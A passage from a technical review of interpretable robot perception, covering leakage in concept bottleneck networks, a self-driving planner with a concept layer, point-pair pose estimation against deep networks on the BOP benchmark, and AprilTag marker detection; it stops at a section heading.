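The audit tested whether the scores depend on the evidence a user would inspect, and for many bird concepts they don't. Correcting the score for "yellow belly" may therefore have an unpredictable effect on a network that learned to associate it with a certain type of head. The audit didn't test interventions by real users.

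### Whether some leakage is useful

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage isn't always harmful. If the list of concepts is incomplete, some leakage may be necessary for a model to be both accurate and open to correction, provided that the extra information stays in the right place. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and consider CUB's list of concepts incomplete, but they object to attributing a model's accuracy to its concepts before checking where that accuracy comes from.

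The kitchen example partly supports the argument. Without a "printed scale" concept, the robot can distinguish mugs from jugs only by using information that the list doesn't express, and for most users a robot that confuses the two half the time would be worse. But it matters where the network encodes this information, because if it uses the handle score, that score becomes a less reliable measure of whether an object has a handle.

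A side channel does the same thing more openly. Designers add unnamed units beside the concepts, and the label layer uses both. The score for a concept such as "handle" can then keep its plain meaning, and a user can see how much of the decision came from the unnamed units. However, correcting a concept may have little effect if the unnamed units influence the label more strongly. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reject side channels because part of the prediction no longer depends on anything a person can understand.

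### Learning from a black-box teacher

Tapli and colleagues instead try to recover the lost accuracy by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They first train an ordinary linear classifier, the teacher, on the backbone's features. They then train the concept network's label layer to match both the teacher's scores for all classes and the correct labels. The label layer still receives only concept scores as input.

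On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the teacher. Distillation closed about a third of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365, the harder dataset.

The backbone made a bigger difference. With Perception Encoder, a newer vision network, the best concept network scored 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for a linear classifier on the same features. The gap is only 0.5 points, but with 100 categories and a nearly perfect teacher, there was little room for a larger one.

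Tapli and colleagues also tested whether the concepts mattered at all. Many recent designs calculate the concept scores as a weighted sum of the features, with no squeezing or rounding, and the label scores as a weighted sum of the concepts. If z is the list of features, the result is

label scores = W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z,

which is just one weighted sum of the features. Given enough concepts, the label layer can undo whatever the concept layer did. Such networks scored above 85% on ImageNet100 with terms from Roman law as their concepts, and also with random strings such as "hboxpfschan".

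A non-linear step between the features and the concept scores prevents the two layers from merging in this way. With it, replacing the proper concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. This is an improvement, but the network still got about 60% of the images right with meaningless concepts, where guessing would get 1%.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why meaningless concepts can work so well. Suppose an image has two features with the values 3 and 1. One random "concept" adds the first feature to twice the second and gets 5. Another subtracts the second from the first and gets 2. Neither number means anything, but anyone who knows the two formulas can solve for the original features, and a label layer can learn to do the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under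 simplifying assumptions, there need only be as many random concepts as there are independent ways in which the features vary. If 2,000 features vary in 50 independent ways, 50 random concepts can be enough.

They also describe faults that would remain even without leakage. Developers seldom have concept labels for their own images, so they often train the concept layer on a different collection, where a "handle" may look different, or use a vision-language model to produce the labels. Random mistakes in those labels tend to cancel out, but consistent ones don't. If the model labels clouds whenever there is sky, the concept network learns to treat sky and clouds as the same concept. A robotics company that labelled its warehouse images this way would face both problems.

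Tapli and colleagues write that distilled networks still need checking for leakage. This seems especially necessary for their best CUB result, 86.7%. The 37% reference applies only to the 112 standard concepts and may not fit another list, but the difference is large enough that researchers should probe for leakage before attributing the result to the concepts.

### Choosing concepts to fit the task

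Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, report the smallest losses. Their method doesn't begin with a list of names. It begins with a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary of patterns, as in FaCT, and with a black-box teacher trained on the same backbone. The method then builds up a short list of patterns:

1. Train a simple label layer on the patterns chosen so far.
2. Find the images on which its scores differ most from the teacher's.
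3. Find the parts of those images that matter to the teacher but not to the label layer.
4. Among the patterns active there, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.
5. Repeat until the label layer is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws. A person or another program names the patterns afterwards. The final label layer can also work with only the first few patterns on the list. It needed two to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to reach 95% confidence on one difficult picture of a polar bear.

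Across six image datasets, the method used 145 patterns on average and scored 0.4 points below its teachers. It matched the teacher on most datasets, came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. When Stammer and colleagues chose patterns at random, the networks used 231 and lost 2.1 points.

These datasets are fairly small, with 7 to 102 classes, and five have 20 or fewer. They don't include CUB. The comparison is also with a teacher on the same backbone rather than the best available network.

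Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number, rather than a list of numbers as in the embedding model. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and the number and consistency of concepts, but do not probe for leakage. A single number can still leak, as the handle score did with a difference of 0.06. Patterns are named only after the list is finished, so at first there is less of a stated meaning for a score to go beyond. The risk arises during naming, when someone may label a pattern "handle" although it responds to something slightly different. Stammer and colleagues say that checking the automatic names remains an open task, though checking 145 names is feasible.

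Concept networks can come very close to the accuracy of a black box on small or moderately hard datasets. On harder ones, such as Places365, they have lost more than ten points of accuracy. Researchers who have looked for leakage in these networks have usually found it. None of these tests involves a cluttered robot scene, in which several half-hidden objects each need their own concepts.

### Named concepts in a self-driving car

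The study closest to a robotic test comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, which develops self-driving cars. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to the network that planned a real car's movements. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

The original planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving. It received a list of surrounding objects from a separate perception system, generated a set of possible paths, and scored each path by how closely it resembled what a human driver would do. The car followed the highest-scoring path. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer, which calculated this score, with two new ones. The first estimated the probability of situations such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the second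 scored the path from those probabilities alone. They trained the new layers to recognise labelled situations and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

A person in the car could read the concept probabilities on a screen and knew that the choice of path depended on them, but nobody could see how the network had computed them. The experiment did not include the perception system, so the study doesn't measure how much making perception interpretable would reduce performance.

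In closed-loop tests, simulations in which the car's actions affect what happens next, the versions with and without concepts differed by less than 1% on every measure of driving performance. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in a public driving challenge, though it was weaker when starting from a standstill. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the project, describes that planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. The version with concepts may therefore trail the best planner by a larger margin.

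The planner drove as well as before, but its concept predictions were much less accurate than its driving. Their average accuracy was 54%, and only 23% of the reported concepts were actually present. One likely reason it could still drive well is leakage. The new layers had to reproduce the original planner's choices through the concept probabilities, so training favored encoding any useful information in them, whether or not it matched the named concepts. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful, and the probabilities did determine the path, but they can do so without accurately representing the concepts they are named after.

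MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) is more favourable, and attributes the concepts' accuracy to a training set of 130 million labelled scenes. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results still contain classification errors.

Despite these errors, the concepts helped an experienced safety driver correct three wrong beliefs about the car:

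- The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, it started to drive again.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place.
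- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the tests at lower speeds.

The driver was right to be cautious. A later analysis found that the planner lacked the inputs needed to handle cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A rule-based safety system had stopped the car. But because the concept layer was so inaccurate, a low probability could also have been the layer's mistake, and the later analysis was needed to rule that out.

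Kenny and colleagues then showed the three situations to 120 people online, some with the concept explanations and the others with a generic explanation. Everyone rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was much lower with the concepts (3.4) than without them (5.5). The concept explanations thus helped people abandon a wrong belief, in situations the team had picked because the driver had been wrong. According to MIT News, larger online studies with recorded drives from Las Vegas also found that people became better at predicting what the car would do.

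This result is better than that of the earlier study of image classifiers, in which explanations made people trust wrong answers. Unlike someone judging a single photograph, the driver could test an explanation by moving the car or removing a cone, but such tests take time. According to the project's web page, as reported by The Rundown AI, the system is a proof of concept tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in each second the driver spends reading them.

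## Geometric matching against deep networks in object pose estimation

The partly transparent networks described so far all keep a learned backbone, so comparing them with black-box networks measures only the performance lost by making the final stage readable. Object pose estimation allows a stricter comparison because pipelines that a person can read from the first measurement to the final answer have competed with deep networks on the same images. These pipelines led by 17 points in 2019 but trailed by 27 points three years later.

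### Why a gripper needs a 6D pose

A box drawn around a part in an image shows a robot roughly where to look, but not how far away the part is or how it is turned. The 6D pose supplies both. If the robot also has a 3D model of the part, it can work out where every edge and hole is, including those on the far side, and choose where to put its fingers. Even a 5-degree error in the estimated orientation of a 240-millimetre bracket can mean that its ends are about 10 millimetres from where the robot expects them.

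### Four numbers for each pair of points

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, which gives a cloud of 3D points. By fitting a small plane to each point's neighbours, a program can estimate the normal, the direction in which the surface faces there. In 2010, Drost, Ulrich and colleagues introduced a way to recognise objects from pairs of such points in *Model Globally, Match Locally*. A point pair feature describes two points, with normals n₁ and n₂, by four numbers:

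F = (‖d‖, ∠(n₁, d), ∠(n₂, d), ∠(n₁, n₂)).

Here d is the line from the first point to the second, ‖d‖ is its length, and ∠ is the angle between two directions.

Suppose the first point is on the flat top of the bracket, 30 millimetres from the edge, and the second is on the side, 40 millimetres below that edge. The line from the first point to the second runs 30 millimetres across and 40 down, so its length is √(30² + 40²) = 50 millimetres. The first normal points straight up, so the cosine of its angle with the line is −40/50 and the angle is 143 degrees. The second normal points sideways, so the cosine is 30/50 and the angle is 53 degrees. The two normals are at right angles, so the feature is (50 mm, 143°, 53°, 90°). It stays the same however the bracket lies in the bin, because moving a rigid object doesn't change the distance or the angles.

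Before the robot starts work, the program computes the feature of every pair of points on the 3D model and sorts the pairs into a lookup table. Pairs with similar features share a cell. By default, a cell covers 12 degrees in each angle and, in distance, 5% of the object's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two of its points. The pair above goes into the cell for distances of 48 to 60 millimetres and angles of 132 to 144, 48 to 60, and 84 to 96 degrees. A model with 500 points has 500 × 499 = 249,500 pairs, counting both orders. The method needs no training images.

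### From matching pairs to a pose

To find the bracket in a new scene, the program picks a reference point and assumes it lies on the bracket. It pairs this point with the other scene points, computes each pair's features, and looks up the model pairs in the same cells. Each match gives a candidate model point for the reference point. Aligning these two points and their normals leaves only the rotation around the normal unknown, and the second points of the two pairs determine that rotation. Each match therefore counts as one vote for a combination of model point and rotation angle.

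If the reference point is on the bracket, its pairs with other bracket points mostly vote for the same combination, which gives a candidate pose, while wrong matches scatter their votes. The program repeats this for many reference points, by default a fifth of the cloud, because many of them lie on other objects. It then groups candidate poses that nearly agree, adds up their votes, and averages the poses in each group.

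Later versions usually refine the result with iterative closest point (ICP), which pairs points on the model with the nearest measured points, moves the model to reduce the distances, and repeats. Vidal, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Method for 6D Pose Estimation of Free-Form Rigid Objects*, added two final checks. One renders the model from the camera's viewpoint and rejects the pose if more than 15% of the model's points would lie in front of the measured surface, in space the camera measured as empty. The other rejects the pose if the model's outline is, on average, more than about five pixels from edges in the scene.

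An engineer can look at something concrete after every step:

| Step | What the engineer can inspect | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Points and normals | The cloud, with an arrow for each normal | Holes where a shiny surface returned no depth |
| Lookup | The model pairs that match a scene pair | Large flat areas, where very many pairs match |
| Voting | The votes for each model point and angle | Two equal peaks, from a nearly symmetrical part |
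| Clustering | The reference points behind each pose | A pose that rests on very few points |
| Refinement | The remaining distance between model and surface | A model that has slid onto a neighbouring part |
| Final checks | Floating points and mismatched outlines | A pose that the camera view rules out |

In Lipton's terms, the method is decomposable but not simulatable. Each vote has a plain meaning, and an engineer can trace it back to two measured points, but nobody could follow the entire calculation by hand. The simulated scenes in the 2010 paper had about 1,690 points on average, and pairing a fifth of them with all the rest makes more than half a million pairs.

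The method's failures are fairly predictable too. In those simulated scenes, it found 98% of the objects that had more than 15% of their surface visible and mostly missed the rest. Accuracy also depends on the time available. Of the objects less than 84% hidden in real laser scans, the method found 97% with a fine sampling of points, at 85 seconds per object, and 89% with a coarser sampling, at about 2 seconds. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021), a doctoral thesis by Tomáš Hodaň, cites a comparison in which point pairs generally outperformed other hand-designed 3D features but did worse on noisy or low-resolution point clouds. The basic method also ignores colour, as *BOP* (2018) points out, so it cannot distinguish two cartons that differ only in their labels.

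### How the BOP benchmark scores a pose

BOP, the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation, has run public challenges since 2017. In its main task from 2019 to 2022, a method received 3D models of the objects beforehand. It then received test images, usually with depth, and a list of the objects visible in each, and had to return their poses. Entrants had to use the same settings for all seven core datasets, whose objects range from groceries to metal parts.

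The score is average recall, which Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020) define in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*. Recall is the share of objects whose pose error is below a threshold, and the benchmark averages it over many thresholds for each of three kinds of error. The first compares only the visible surface, the second measures the largest displacement of any point on the object, and the third measures that displacement in image pixels. The second is the most relevant to grasping, because a large displacement anywhere on the surface makes a successful grasp less likely. Each dataset's score is the average of the three, and the overall score, given here out of 100, is the average over the seven datasets.

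For the displacement error, the ten thresholds run from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter. If the estimated pose puts some point on the bracket 30 millimetres from its true place, the error is 12.5% of the diameter. The pose fails the 5% and 10% thresholds and passes the other eight, so it scores 80%, although a gripper might well miss the part. Average recall is useful for ranking methods, but it does not measure the share of parts a robot would pick up.

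### Networks overtake point pairs

Methods based on point pairs took the first five places in the 2019 BOP Challenge. *Results of the BOP Challenge 2019* (Hodaň, Brachmann and colleagues, 2019) lists the method of Vidal and colleagues first, with a score of 56.9. The best entry that estimated poses with a neural network scored 39.8, even with ICP refinement. For this task, then, choosing an interpretable method did not reduce accuracy.

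A year later, CosyPose won with 69.8. It finds objects with one network, estimates a rough pose with a second, improves it with a third, and finishes with ICP. In 2022, GDRNPP reached 83.7. Sundermeyer, Hodaň and colleagues (2023), in *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation*, report that 18 of that year's 23 new entries beat CosyPose and that all 23 used deep networks. The table shows average recall overall and on ITODD, a dataset of industrial parts, along with times averaged over all seven datasets.

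| Year | Method | How it finds the pose | Overall | ITODD | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Vidal and colleagues | Point pairs | 56.9 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| 2019 | Drost and colleagues, with edges | Point pairs | 55.0 | 57.0 | 87.6 |
| 2020 | CosyPose | Networks, then ICP | 69.8 | 31.3 | 13.7 |
| 2020 | König and Drost | Network detector, then point pairs | 63.9 | 48.3 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | GDRNPP | Networks | 83.7 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
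| 2022 | GDRNPP, fast version | Networks, then a depth correction | 80.5 | 58.8 | 0.2 |

GDRNPP first detects each object and crops the image around it. A network then predicts which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. Earlier methods passed such predictions to a geometric solver, but GDRNPP passes them to another small network that outputs the pose, so it has fewer interpretable steps than some of its predecessors.

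The 27-point gap between GDRNPP and the best point-pair method varies a lot between datasets. GDRNPP scores 96.6 against 87.6 on TUD-L, and 92.1 against 45.0 on YCB-V. *IndustryShapes* (Sapoutzoglou, Vaggelis and colleagues, 2026) describes TUD-L as showing household objects without clutter or occlusion, and YCB-V as showing textured household objects that are grouped and partly hidden. Ignoring colour probably hurts point-pair methods on YCB-V, but it can't be the only reason they lost, because they also trail by 34 points on T-LESS, whose parts have no texture.

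### Training images and the domain gap

Networks did badly at first largely because of their training data. They need many images labelled with exact poses, and labelling real photographs that way takes a lot of work, so researchers drew 3D models on top of random photographs instead. The resulting images looked little like a real bin because the lighting and shadows were wrong and objects floated in mid-air. This difference between training and real images is called the domain gap. Point-pair methods avoid it because they take their features directly from the shape of the 3D model.

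For the 2020 challenge, the organisers gave every team 350,000 photorealistic images, 50,000 per dataset. Their open-source program, BlenderProc, dropped virtual objects into an empty cube under simulated gravity so they landed in natural-looking piles. It randomly varied the wall materials, the lighting and the shininess of the objects, then traced rays of light to produce each image. Each image took 1 to 3 seconds on a desktop computer, and the program automatically recorded the objects' exact poses.

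Hodaň and colleagues measured the effect by training CosyPose on different kinds of images. The pasted images in the first column show the objects in the same poses as the photorealistic images, so the two kinds differ only in appearance.

| Test set | Pasted on photographs | Photorealistic | Photorealistic and real |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS | 6.1 | 64.0 | 72.8 |
| TUD-L | 49.5 | 68.5 | 82.3 |
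| YCB-V | 26.5 | 57.4 | 82.1 |

The improvement on T-LESS is large, but realism may not account for all of it. When the researchers gave the grey T-LESS models random surface textures and made twenty times as many pasted images, the score rose from 6.1 to 45.3. Random textures may force a network to rely on shape. Randomly distorting the training images also raised accuracy on T-LESS, from 37.0 to 63.8, according to the CosyPose paper.

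The photorealistic images helped most with detecting the objects. CosyPose still scored 60.0 on T-LESS when only the detector was trained on them and the two pose networks were trained on the improved pasted images, compared with 45.3 when all three networks were trained on the improved pasted images.

The same photorealistic images were available in 2020 and 2022, so they do not explain the further rise from 69.8 to 83.7. Sundermeyer and colleagues attribute it mostly to better network designs and training methods. GDRNPP used a newer backbone and varied its training images more strongly, and its better detector accounts for about 4 of the 14 points. The domain gap between synthetic and real images also shrank. For methods using only colour images, leaving out real training images lowered scores by 15.8 points in 2020 and 6.2 in 2022, averaged over the three datasets that have such images.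 GDRNPP with depth added scored 82.7 when trained only on synthetic images.

### Industrial parts

ITODD is the core dataset closest to factory work. *Introducing MVTec ITODD* (Drost, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017) describes its 28 parts and more than 800 scenes, recorded by two industrial 3D sensors and three greyscale cameras. Drost and Ulrich work for MVTec, a machine-vision software company, and also developed point pair features. The dataset has no real training images, and some parts are so glossy that the sensors miss areas of their surface.

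Point-pair methods stayed competitive longest on industrial parts. Sundermeyer and colleagues write that the best point-pair approach had scored 48.3 on ITODD before GDRNPP scored 67.9. That 48.3 came from König and Drost's hybrid, but the same paper's results table includes an older point-pair method, the 2010 method with edges added, which scored 57.0. This is the right figure for a fully transparent pipeline, so the gap on industrial parts in 2022 was 11 points rather than 20.

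Using edges raised the method's score on ITODD to 57.0 but made it much slower. Without edges, it scored 31.6 and averaged 7.7 seconds per image across the seven datasets. Preferring poses whose contours line up with edges in the depth data raised the score to 46.2 and the average time to 80 seconds. A version that also used the camera image scored 57.0 and took 88 seconds. The fast version of GDRNPP scored only 2 points higher on ITODD but took about a quarter of a second. Entrants ran their methods on different computers, so the ratio of nearly 400 to 1 is only a rough guide, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

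GDRNPP's win on ITODD also depended on its detector. With the organisers' standard detections, which came from a 2020 network, it scored 54.3, slightly less than the readable method. It also used a separate pose network for each part. A version with one pose network for the whole dataset scored 35.6, compared with 58.8 for the fast version, which corrects its poses in the same way. A factory with hundreds of parts would have to train and store hundreds of networks to get the higher accuracy.

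### A learned detector with point-pair voting

In König and Drost's hybrid, a network marks the pixels that belong to each object, and point-pair voting then runs only on the 3D points inside each mask. Masking removes most of the clutter and most of the point pairs before voting starts. If a mask holds a tenth of the scene's points, there are about a hundredth as many pairs to check. The hybrid came second in 2020 with 63.9 and was the most accurate method that took less than a second. *6D Pose Estimation with Combined Deep Learning and 3D Vision Techniques* (2021) describes a grasping system that divides the work in the same way.

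An engineer can still see the mask and trace how the hybrid fitted the model to the points, but cannot tell why the network produced that mask. If the mask covers two touching parts, the voting starts from bad data. On ITODD, the hybrid scored 9 points below the slow method with edges, which uses no learned detector.

Two entries from 2022, ZTE_PPF and GDRNPP, started from the organisers' standard detections, so their scores allow a comparison of the pose stage alone. ZTE_PPF, which estimated poses with point pairs, scored 57.8 overall and 47.0 on ITODD, a dataset of industrial parts. GDRNPP scored 79.8 and 54.3. The interpretable pose stage therefore scored 22 points lower overall but only 7 points lower on industrial parts. This is the cleanest measurement in these results of the performance lost by using an interpretable pose stage, though a stronger point-pair implementation might have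 narrowed the gap.

### Objects a network has never seen

In 2023, BOP added a task closer to the conditions under which point-pair methods had always worked. A method gets the 3D model of a new object and has five minutes on one graphics card to prepare for it, which rules out lengthy training. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 82.1, by FreeZeV2.1, less than 4 points below the 85.6 of the best method trained on the test objects. FreeZeV2.1 needed 25 seconds per image, while Co-op scored 75.9 in 0.8 seconds. On ITODD, FreeZeV2.1 scored 74.2, more than GDRNPP had reached after training on that dataset's objects. BOP (2025) has since listed best scores of 86.0 for known objects and 82.5 for new ones.

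FreeZeV2.1 works much like a point-pair method. It describes points on the model and in the scene, matches similar ones, and uses RANSAC to find a pose on which many matches agree. RANSAC fits poses to small random sets of matches and keeps the one that the most other matches support. ICP then refines that pose. A person can follow these steps but, as in image classification, can't interpret the features they rely on. Two pretrained networks, one for images and one for 3D shape, describe the points with long lists of unnamed numbers instead of a distance and three angles. Other networks supply the masks.

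Detecting objects is now harder than estimating their poses. The best detector for new objects scored 52.0 in average precision, which penalises false alarms as well as missed objects, compared with 79.8 for the best detector trained on the objects. Nguyen and colleagues call detection the main bottleneck. An interpretable pose stage would not remove it, because that stage cannot estimate the pose of an object the detector has missed.

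### Bin picking in 2025

In 2025, BOP introduced three industrial datasets with several camera views of each scene: XYZ-IBD, IPD and an extended ITODD. *BioDet* (2025) describes XYZ-IBD as particularly demanding because its metallic parts are randomly stacked and heavily occluded. On BOP's leaderboard for parts seen in training, the top entry, from October 2025, scores 84.1 using several views and takes more than six minutes per image. According to its description, it consists of a learned detector and a pose-refinement network. An entry that uses a single view with depth scores 70.2 in 0.9 seconds. Both scores are average precision, measured without giving the methods a list of the visible objects, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

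The organisers also helped to run a bin-picking challenge in which teams first worked with ten industrial parts from IPD, then submitted programs for ten new parts, and finally had a real robot pick up the new parts. In the first two phases, a pose counted as correct only if no point on the part was off by more than a threshold of 2 to 20 millimetres. The 30-millimetre error on the bracket, which gets 80% of the credit for displacement in BOP's average recall, would get no credit in those phases.

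Huang, Li and colleagues, whose two entries took first and third place, compare their methods in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*. The table shows results on the first ten parts, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Method | BOP precision | Challenge score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDRN with ICP, trained on the parts | 0.719 | 0.309 | 6.2 |
| FoundationPose, not trained on them | 0.855 | 0.581 | 29.8 |
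| SAM-6D, not trained on them, one view | 0.768 | 0.411 | 4.9 |
| SAM-6D, several views | 0.886 | 0.568 | 11.5 |

The network trained on synthetic images of the parts, a relative of GDRNPP, did worst. Huang and colleagues blame the domain gap, since the synthetic images did not reproduce factory lighting and bare metal well enough. The comparison does not prove this, because the methods differ in design and in how they use depth. But further training SAM-6D on synthetic images of the parts reduced its precision at the millimetre thresholds from 0.614 to 0.587, which supports their explanation. The domain gap that limited networks in 2019 is still a problem for shiny industrial parts. Huang and colleagues did not test point pairs, so it is unknown whether these would have done better.

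The ranking changed again on the real robot. FoundationPose had scored 0.54 on the new parts and SAM-6D 0.31, yet SAM-6D came first and FoundationPose third. Huang and colleagues explain that the robot could tolerate slightly inaccurate poses but could not pick up a part the system had missed, and that SAM-6D missed fewer parts because it used several views. The organisers published only the ranking, not the share of successful picks. The winning team considers its methods too slow and too inaccurate for industrial use.

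General-purpose AI models are not yet a substitute for dedicated pose estimation methods. *BOP-Refer* (2026) tests whether they can locate objects in 3D from a single image and a verbal description. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 12.4 out of 100 overall, 34.7 on YCB-V, and 0.0 on the industrial parts of IPD. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.3 overall.

### Geometry that remains in use

Iterative closest point (ICP) has stayed in use longer than the method whose results it once refined. In 2020, it raised the scores of two networks, CosyPose and Pix2Pose, by 6 and 25 points respectively. GDRNPP replaced it with a learned refinement step, which scored 3 points higher than a simple depth correction but took 6 seconds longer. FreeZeV2.1 then went back to ICP. Most of the leading methods also start from an exact 3D model of the object, which a factory often has before the parts arrive.

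A user can also check a pose without understanding how a network found it. The program can place the model in the estimated pose, measure its distance from the depth points and apply the same floating-point and outline tests as Vidal and colleagues. This catches many gross errors but not all of them, especially without depth. One of GDRNPP's detectors confused two clamps that differed only in size, and the drawn model still looked plausible in the image because a large clamp far away looks like a small one nearby.

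MVTec offered point-pair matching as a ready-made function in its HALCON software, which the BOP organisers used for their 2018 tests. Researchers have continued to develop variants, as in *A Fast Point Cloud Recognition Algorithm Based on Keypoint Pair Feature*. The method suits a workstation with a few rigid parts, a good 3D sensor and at least a second available for each pick, particularly if an engineer has to explain each failure. Adding a part takes minutes and requires no training images. This used to be an advantage over deep networks, but networks for unseen objects can now do the same, although they need a graphics card.

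## What a structured setting supplies to a transparent method

Point-pair matching needs no training images because a factory can supply an exact 3D model of each part. Other fully transparent perception methods also depend on what their setting supplies. Their rules are short enough to read because each assumes some fact about the world, and the methods stay in structured domains because people there can guarantee that fact. Outside those domains, the rules still run but return wrong answers or no answer.

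| What the setting supplies | What a method can then do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known shape | Search for the pose in which a stored model fits the measurements | The method has nothing to fit |
| Known appearance | Look for one specific pattern, such as a black square with a code inside | It misses the object or mistakes something else for it |
| Static scene | Attribute all movement in the image to the camera | A passer-by makes the robot misjudge its own movement |
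| Finished list of objects | Choose among a few names and apply a rule to each | An unlisted object gets a wrong name or none |

Neural networks can learn shape and appearance from examples, but most of them also need a complete list of object types in advance. They assume that the types of object a robot meets are exactly those in its training data, which Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) call the closed-set assumption in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*. This assumption eventually fails in a home or on a street, and a detector may then confidently label an unknown object as a familiar one.

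### Reading a printed marker

Printed markers supply almost everything in the table at once. Olson, in *AprilTag*, introduced a black-and-white square that resembles a very coarse QR code and gives a robot both an identity and a 6D pose from a single image. Wang and Olson, in *AprilTag 2*, describe a faster detector, which works as follows:

1. Turn the image black and white. The program finds the darkest and brightest values around each pixel and uses their midpoint as the threshold. If nearby values run from 40 to 200, pixels above 120 become white. The threshold varies across the image, so a shadow over part of the tag does little harm.
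2. Group touching pixels of the same colour into regions, and collect the points along each border between a black region and a white one.
3. Fit four straight lines to each border. Discard the shape if the lines fit badly or the corners are far from right angles.
4. Use the four corners to work out where each cell of the code should lie, read each cell as black or white, and look up the result in a list of valid codes.
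5. Calculate the pose from the corners, the camera's focal length and the printed size of the tag.

Step 3 accepts light switches, reflections and many other four-sided shapes, so the detector relies on step 4 to reject them. Tags in one common family have 36 cells, which can form about 69 billion patterns. Only 587 are valid codes, and any two differ in at least 11 cells however the tags are rotated. If the detector tolerates up to two misread cells, each code covers 1 + 36 + 630 = 667 patterns, so all 587 cover about 392,000. A random pattern therefore has a 0.00057% chance of passing. Wang and Olson ran the detector on 421,049 photographs that contained no tags. It found 13.6 million four-sided shapes and accepted six.

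A smaller code gives much less protection. In *LFTag*, Wang (2020) tested a 16-cell family on a similar collection of 266,995 photographs, also tolerating two misread cells, and got 412,243 false detections.

The pose depends on facts that someone has to enter correctly, such as the tag's width. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a tag 12 centimetres wide appears 600 × 0.12 / 2 = 36 pixels wide at a distance of 2 metres. If a technician prints the tag at 10 centimetres and forgets to change the width setting from 12, the tag appears 30 pixels wide at that distance. The program then places it 2.4 metres away, and nothing in the image reveals the mistake.

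### Distance, blur and covered borders

Wang's range tests simulated a camera with a focal length of 320 pixels and tags one metre wide. The current detector, AprilTag 3, first missed a 36-cell tag at 23.4 metres, where the tag was about 14 pixels wide. Processing the image at half resolution took about a third of the time and cut the range to 19.7 metres. Range grows with the size of the tag, so the same camera could read a 12-centimetre tag up to about 2.8 metres away. At a fixed distance, the detector first missed the tag when the tag was turned 77.5 degrees from facing the camera.

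Real robots need a safety margin because their cameras move. *Star-Searcher* (2024) describes a drone that searched two indoor courses for 12-centimetre tags and found all 16. Its developers capped its speed at 1.6 metres a second to limit motion blur, and they counted a tag as observable only within 2 metres.

In *BlobBoards*, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) photographed tags 4 to 12 centimetres wide from 1 to 3 metres away, at angles up to edge-on. AprilTag 3 detected 74% of the tags and 69% of the smallest ones. Its tilt estimates were wrong by more than 10 degrees 3 times at one metre, 27 times at two and 94 times at three. A small square seen almost head-on looks nearly the same whether it leans slightly one way or the other, and the program sometimes returns the wrong tilt.

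Covering part of a tag reduces detection the most. When Pritts and colleagues masked 10% of each tag, the detection rate fell from 74% to 11%, and at 20% the detector found nothing. Their mask always crossed the tag's border, which is the worst case for a method that has to fit four sides. An engineer could have predicted this from step 3. Olson's original detector could bridge gaps in the border, but Wang and Olson gave up that ability for speed, since most users reject tags with misread cells anyway. Losses are smaller in milder conditions. *EVPropNet* (2021) reports that AprilTag 3 found every tag in clean views and 61.9% when parts were covered or badly exposed.

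A known pattern makes a transparent detector good enough for many jobs, but learned methods can read the pattern in worse conditions. The neural detector in *DeepTag* (2021) read AprilTags and several other marker types under more noise and motion blur than the markers' original detectors could tolerate. Pritts and colleagues replaced the square marker with a board of hundreds of printed blobs and trained a network to recognise each blob by its neighbours. A geometric check then confirms that the matches fit a single pose. Their system detected 69% of the boards when half of each was covered. It took 2 seconds per image on a graphics card, whereas AprilTag took 0.11 seconds on an ordinary processor.

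### Finding the camera by matching corners

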